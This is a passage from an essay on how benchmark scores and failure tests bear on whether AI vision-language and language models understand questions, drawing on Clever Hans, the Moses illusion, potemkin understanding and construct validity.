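### How much a score tells us

A score supports the hypothesis that a system understands if the score is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false:

odds after the score = odds before the score × P(score | understands) / P(score | does not understand)

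The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the score is no evidence either way.

Always answering "yes" to questions that begin "Do you see a" scores 87%. Suppose a system answers 87 out of 100 such questions correctly. A system that understood the questions might well get this score, but if 87 of the correct answers are "yes", a program that always says "yes" is certain to get it. The likelihood ratio of understanding to always saying "yes" is therefore at most 1, so the score is no evidence for understanding over always saying "yes". If half of the correct answers were "no", that program would score 50%, and random guessing would get 87 or more right less than once in a hundred trillion tests.

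We can learn more from the individual answers than from the total. For the next table, we assume that a system that understands is right 95% of the time, and that the alternative system says "yes" 98% of the time, whatever the question.

| Correct answer | System's answer | Probability if it understands | Probability if it nearly always says "yes" | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
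| Yes | No | 0.05 | 0.02 | 2.5 |
| No | No | 0.95 | 0.02 | 47.5 |
| No | Yes | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

Twenty correct "yes" answers multiply the odds of understanding over the rival by about 0.54, which slightly favours the rival, while a single correct "no" multiplies them by 47.5. Someone who initially thought the rival was four times as likely as understanding would think understanding was about twelve times as likely as the rival after one correct "no". Most of the evidence therefore comes from the 13 questions whose answer is "no", but average accuracy gives them no extra weight.

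This calculation compares understanding with only one alternative explanation. The system might instead look for the object named in the question and ignore everything else. It would then answer "Do you see a clock?" as well as a system that understood the question, so even a correct "no" would not be evidence against this explanation. To rule it out, a test needs questions that such a system would get wrong, such as "Do you see a clock that isn't round?" A high score is evidence only against explanations that predict a lower one, and nobody can list all the alternatives in advance.

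### Clever Hans and the lookup table

Clever Hans, a horse that performed in Berlin in the early 1900s, is a well-known case of right answers with the wrong explanation. Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof, and his owner sincerely believed he could calculate. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner. People made tiny involuntary movements when Hans reached the right number, and he stopped tapping when he saw them.

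Hans's skill was reading people's movements. Pfungst discovered this by separating the cue from the correct answer. More questions of the original kind would not have revealed it, because Hans would have kept answering them correctly. Tests such as VQA 2.0 and NaturalBench similarly separate the common answer from the correct one.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that even perfect behaviour doesn't prove intelligence. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything a person could type in a conversation of limited length. It could pass any test of that length, but it would only be looking up replies, and the intelligence in them would belong to the people who wrote them. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

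A lookup table for VQA would need an entry for every combination of picture and question. The 5,305 words in Mudrakarta and colleagues' largest vocabulary can form about 4 × 10¹⁸ five-word strings to pair with each picture. No real system works this way, but Block's argument only requires that such a machine be possible in principle. The argument therefore shows that a behavioural test can never be a logical proof of understanding. It only slightly weakens the evidence from a varied test, because a complete table is a very unlikely explanation for success on such a test.

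A system could still rely heavily on remembered examples. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh tested this in 2016 by measuring how far each test question and its picture were from the most similar training examples. For their system without attention, accuracy fell as the distance grew (a correlation of −0.41), and distance alone correctly predicted 67.5% of the system's mistakes. For example, the system failed on a question about a green cone when the training data included similar questions about cones but none with the answer "green". For the winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge, the correlation was only −0.14 and not statistically significant, so reliance on similar examples seems to explain less of its success.

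### From failure to a lack of understanding

The opposite inference is that if a system answers an altered question wrongly, and a system that understood would not have done so, then this system does not understand. Here too, the second premise is the doubtful one. If systems that understand often fail in the same way, a failure is only weak evidence against understanding.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) make this inference about text models in *Out of Order*. They shuffled the words of a sentence and found that models based on BERT kept between 75% and 90% of their correct predictions on five tasks. They expected a system that truly understood language to reject a shuffled sentence, or to perform at chance if it couldn't. But a person can probably guess what "lung cancer marijuana give you How can smoking?" means, as with the shuffled questions given to ViLBERT.

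Swapping two nouns is a better test, because it often leaves a grammatical sentence with a different meaning, such as "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" The models kept 86–98% of their correct predictions after such swaps. Even here, keeping the same prediction isn't always a mistake. The highest figure comes from judging whether a film review is positive, and swapping two nouns rarely turns praise into criticism.

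A sixth task was to judge whether a sentence was grammatical. Accuracy fell from 100% to about 51% on shuffled sentences, because the models called most of them unacceptable. Each task had its own models, but all started from the same kinds of pretrained network. Such networks can evidently learn to use word order when a task requires it, so their failure to use it on the other tasks is partly due to what those tasks rewarded.

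Agrawal, Batra and Parikh made a similar point about VQA when they remarked that such behaviour is in a sense correct. They added that they used words like "stubborn" only to communicate their results easily, and they left open whether the remedy was a new kind of model or a dataset with different biases. Their remark explains the failures, but a system that does what its training rewarded may still ignore the word "symmetrical". That failure is evidence about the trained system, and much weaker evidence about what similar networks could learn from other data.

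### Strange questions and forced answers

A question about speaking bricks is unlike anything in the 2017 network's training data, and the network had to pick one of 3,000 answers. So its answer "very" doesn't show that it took the bricks to be speaking.

People behave similarly when they have to choose from a list. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes an experiment with meaningless patterns that image classifiers confidently label as familiar objects. Nobody would spontaneously call one of these patterns a crossword puzzle, but when people had to choose among labels available to the machine, such as "crossword puzzle", "bagel" and "starfish", they agreed with the machine more often than chance. They may have been confident that the label they chose was the best on offer without thinking it was true.

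To show that a network's answers to nonsense questions are abnormal, researchers would have to give people the same questions, pictures and list of answers. The network kept its original answer 75.6% of the time when the question's subject changed. This would be useful evidence about its understanding if people kept theirs much less often, but little evidence if they did so about as often.

This objection applies mainly to nonsense questions and systems that can't refuse. It doesn't explain why VLMs apply the usual rule for winning a board game when the prompt states the opposite rule, since the altered question is meaningful and has a correct answer.

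### People miss words too

When people hear the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most answer "two", although in the Bible Noah built the ark. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) describes the first study of this Moses illusion, by Erickson and Mattson in 1981. Participants were warned that some questions might be unanswerable, but they still gave the expected answer to 52.3% of the distorted questions, even though they knew the relevant facts. The study used only four such questions, according to a summary table by Buttner (2002).

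Speckmann and Unkelbach used 40 questions, half of them distorted, and always let participants say that a question couldn't be answered. In an experiment with 200 people, they also checked afterwards whether each person knew the fact that had been distorted. Even when people knew it, they answered as if the question were undistorted 52% of the time. Money helped only a little. Students who won or lost 30 cents per answer fell for 8.05 of 20 distorted questions on average, compared with 9.58 for students with nothing at stake.

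These results set a more realistic standard for VLMs. The 200 people rejected about a third of the distorted questions and 2% of the normal ones. The closed models in He and Chen declined 16% of unanswerable questions and 2% of answerable ones. The two sets of questions differed too much to conclude that people did better, but people were clearly far from perfect.

People often seem to miss a mistake in a question, rather than notice it and politely ignore it. Speckmann and Unkelbach describe an earlier experiment, by Reder and Kusbit, that tested this. Some people had to take each question literally, and others had to overlook small mistakes. If people normally noticed a mistake and then decided to ignore it, overlooking mistakes should have been harder because it adds a step, but it was easier. Researchers could give a VLM the same two instructions to find out why it doesn't point out a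 user's mistakes.

A language model can also fill in information that is missing from a question. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), researchers removed an essential phrase from a definition. GPT-5.2 put the phrase back when it restated the definition in its reasoning, then judged the incomplete version correct. In 78 cases, both reasoning models in the study accepted a false definition that at least one model without reasoning rejected. The researchers note that people would also find some of these changes hard to spot.

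Ordinary reading can be shallow even without a false premise. After reading "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib", people often say that Anna dressed the baby, although the sentence means that she dressed herself. *Good enough processing* also reports that people sometimes take "The dog was bitten by the man" to mean that the dog bit the man. According to *Good-Enough Representations in Language Comprehension*, the meaning people get from a sentence often doesn't match its true content. Ferreira and Patson (2007) compare this kind of reading to the quick rules of thumb people use to make decisions.

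Such errors don't always mean that the reader failed to analyse the sentence. *Error-Driven Retrieval in Agreement Attraction Rarely Leads to Misinterpretation* describes later evidence that people may work out the right structure of the sentence about Anna but fail to suppress their first interpretation. Similarly, Yoon and colleagues found that "not" affected Gemma's processing, but sometimes too weakly to change its answer.

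Nobody concludes from these mistakes that people don't understand English, so a similar mistake by a model is weak evidence on its own that the model doesn't understand. But people make them more often when the wrong name is close in meaning to the right one, and the Moses illusion disappeared when Erickson and Mattson replaced "Moses" with "Nixon". Replacing "flower" with "childhood" is more like using "Nixon", so the illusion is a weak defense of the 2017 network. The VLMs in PVFH-Bench did show a pattern similar to people's, since they objected more often to absent objects that didn't resemble anything in the picture.

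For a fair comparison, researchers would have to test people on the same pictures with both similar and dissimilar replacements, give them a way to object, and check that they had seen the relevant object. People might do better than they do on the Moses question, because they could look at the picture instead of relying on memory. If people failed as often as a model and on the same questions, the model's failures would give no reason to think that it understood less than they did.

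The human controls described so far don't provide this. For example, Shah, Balaji and colleagues left out the questions on which people's answers changed, so their control can't show how often added details would mislead people.

### Competence and performance

Firestone's main distinction is between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does when tested. In experiments where objects appear to float, babies stare longer, as if surprised. They know that unsupported objects fall, but a baby who drops a toy may seem not to know this because clumsiness hides the knowledge.

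Similarly, when a picture shows a cat's shape with an elephant's skin, most image classification networks answer "elephant", while people answer "cat". Firestone describes a study that trained networks on pictures in which texture didn't help identify the object. These networks used shape instead, so the original networks relied on texture because their training allowed it, not because such networks can't use shape.

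Researchers can also make people and networks seem to differ by choosing material that suits people. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) warn about this bias in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a picture, but below a certain size their accuracy drops sharply. Networks shown the same patches got worse gradually, which suggested that they recognised objects differently. According to Firestone, when Funke's group used patches chosen for the networks, the networks' accuracy also dropped sharply.

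*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for a related bias, the tendency to judge other minds or machines against an exaggerated idea of what people can do. The Moses illusion shows how easy it is to make this mistake without also testing people.

There is some evidence that language models can answer direct questions correctly but fail to apply the same information. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares direct questions about what characters think with questions that require applying that information. On one benchmark, models scored 21 to 72 points lower on the applied questions. Showing a Qwen model examples raised its accuracy on a difficult part of another benchmark from 38.0% to 66.5%.

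A model that improves after receiving help may not have had the ability before, because examples can teach it something new. Improvement is better evidence of an existing ability when the change that caused it supplied no relevant information, as when meaningless labels helped Alam's models follow a reversed rule.

The appeal to competence also needs limits, or it could excuse every failure. Someone who thinks a model has a hidden ability should be able to describe a fair test that would reveal it. If the model fails that test, the case for a real gap in ability is stronger. In an example Firestone gives, nine networks judged whether two shapes were the same. They did no better than chance, or only slightly better, although they had the same two possible answers as people, who found the task trivial. A person who relies on a VLM's answers gains nothing from information inside the model that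 never affects those answers.

### Understanding some constructions and not others

Both arguments so far treat understanding as something a system either has or lacks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) rejects this assumption because mental abilities vary in degree even among people. A gap between human and model scores therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability entirely. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) rejects both the claim that models think like humans and the claim that they understand nothing. It says models have "functional understanding" in limited areas but lack the bodily experience and stable internal state that human-like understanding would need.

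This fits the VQA results better than a single verdict on whether a model understands. For example, Qwen3-VL-8B seems to handle negation fairly well when it is expressed with "not", but not when it is expressed in other words.

Saying that a model partly understands questions is informative only if we specify which constructions it understands. Otherwise, the claim fits any score between chance and 100%. A useful claim should also include a prediction of how the model will do on new examples of those constructions. Comparisons with people should be equally specific, since people also struggle with some constructions and not others.

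### Tests made for people

Exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, put this idea in mathematical form. An interpretation f of a concept labels every possible example as right or wrong, and f* is the correct interpretation. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S such that, for every interpretation f that a person might have,

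if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*

A person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must understand the concept. The same questions are a valid test of a model if every way it could misunderstand the concept is also a way people could misunderstand it. Otherwise, the model can answer them all correctly and still misunderstand the concept, which is called potemkin understanding.

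"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, and then had to recognise, produce and edit examples of the ones they had defined correctly. Their "potemkin rate", a measure of failure on these tasks, was 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for each of the other two. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

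A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues did test a stricter keystone, which required some correct classifications as well as a correct definition, and the models' later answers improved only modestly. But they give only examples, not scores, as evidence that people would find the tasks easy, so the claim that no person would show this pattern remains untested.

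The post also objects that Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rates, and it halves all three to undo this. They say they doubled only the rate for recognising examples, where guessing is right half the time. The actual error rate there was about 28%, but the rates for producing and editing examples seem to have been 40%, as published. The post accepts that the results are some evidence of poor generalisation.

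The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones. These models already differed widely in how often they contradicted themselves when judging examples they had produced, with GPT-4o doing so about 32% of the time and o3-mini less than 2%.

The theoretical point doesn't depend on these rates. If a person correctly answers "How symmetrical are the bricks?", we can safely assume they wouldn't treat "spherical" as a synonym for "symmetrical". We can't assume this about a network, so a VQA test also has to include the question "How spherical are the bricks?"

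### Whether a benchmark measures what it claims to

Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the benchmark articles presented evidence of validity, 32.4% compared models with people, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

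Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of an ability separately and controlling for other skills a task requires. They also recommend asking a question in several wordings, which human exams rarely do. A VQA researcher who wants to measure understanding of questions should also check whether the model can recognize the relevant objects and answer in the required format.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two further checks. Different tests of the same ability should give related results (convergent validity), and results from tests of different abilities should be less closely related (discriminant validity). If understanding questions is a single ability, models that do well with negation should also tend to do well with reversed rules and false premises. Scores on these tests should correlate more strongly with one another than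 with scores on a test of visual perception, such as counting objects. The studies described here mostly tested different models, so their results can't settle whether understanding questions is a single ability.

### What each kind of evidence can support

Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary accuracy still predicts how well a model will answer new questions from the same source. This conclusion is legitimate, but it is narrower than concluding that the model understands the questions. The table lists similar conclusions for other kinds of evidence.

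| Evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| High accuracy on an ordinary test | Similar accuracy on new questions of the same kind | How much of each question the system needs |
| A clear gain over a system that lacks one input | The system gets useful information from that input | Whether it interprets the input correctly |
| A low attribution for a word | The word is worth changing in a further test | Whether changing the word would change the answer |
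| The same answer after deleting a word that people need | The system can produce that answer without the word | Whether it uses the word when it is present |
| The same answer after the correct answer has changed | The system mishandled that change | Whether it missed the word, misread it or gave it too little weight |
| Different answers to equivalent questions | At least one answer is wrong, and wording affects the result | Whether the system has the relevant knowledge |
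| Rejecting false premises while accepting closely matched valid questions | The system checks the question against the picture | Whether it does so for other kinds of premise |
| A classifier finds the right answer in a model's internal activity | The information is available inside the model | Whether the model uses it |
| A failure that disappears when the prompt changes but adds no relevant information | The model had an ability that the first prompt did not bring out | How often it uses the ability in practice |
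| High group accuracy on new questions that vary one construction | The system handles that construction reliably | Whether it handles others |
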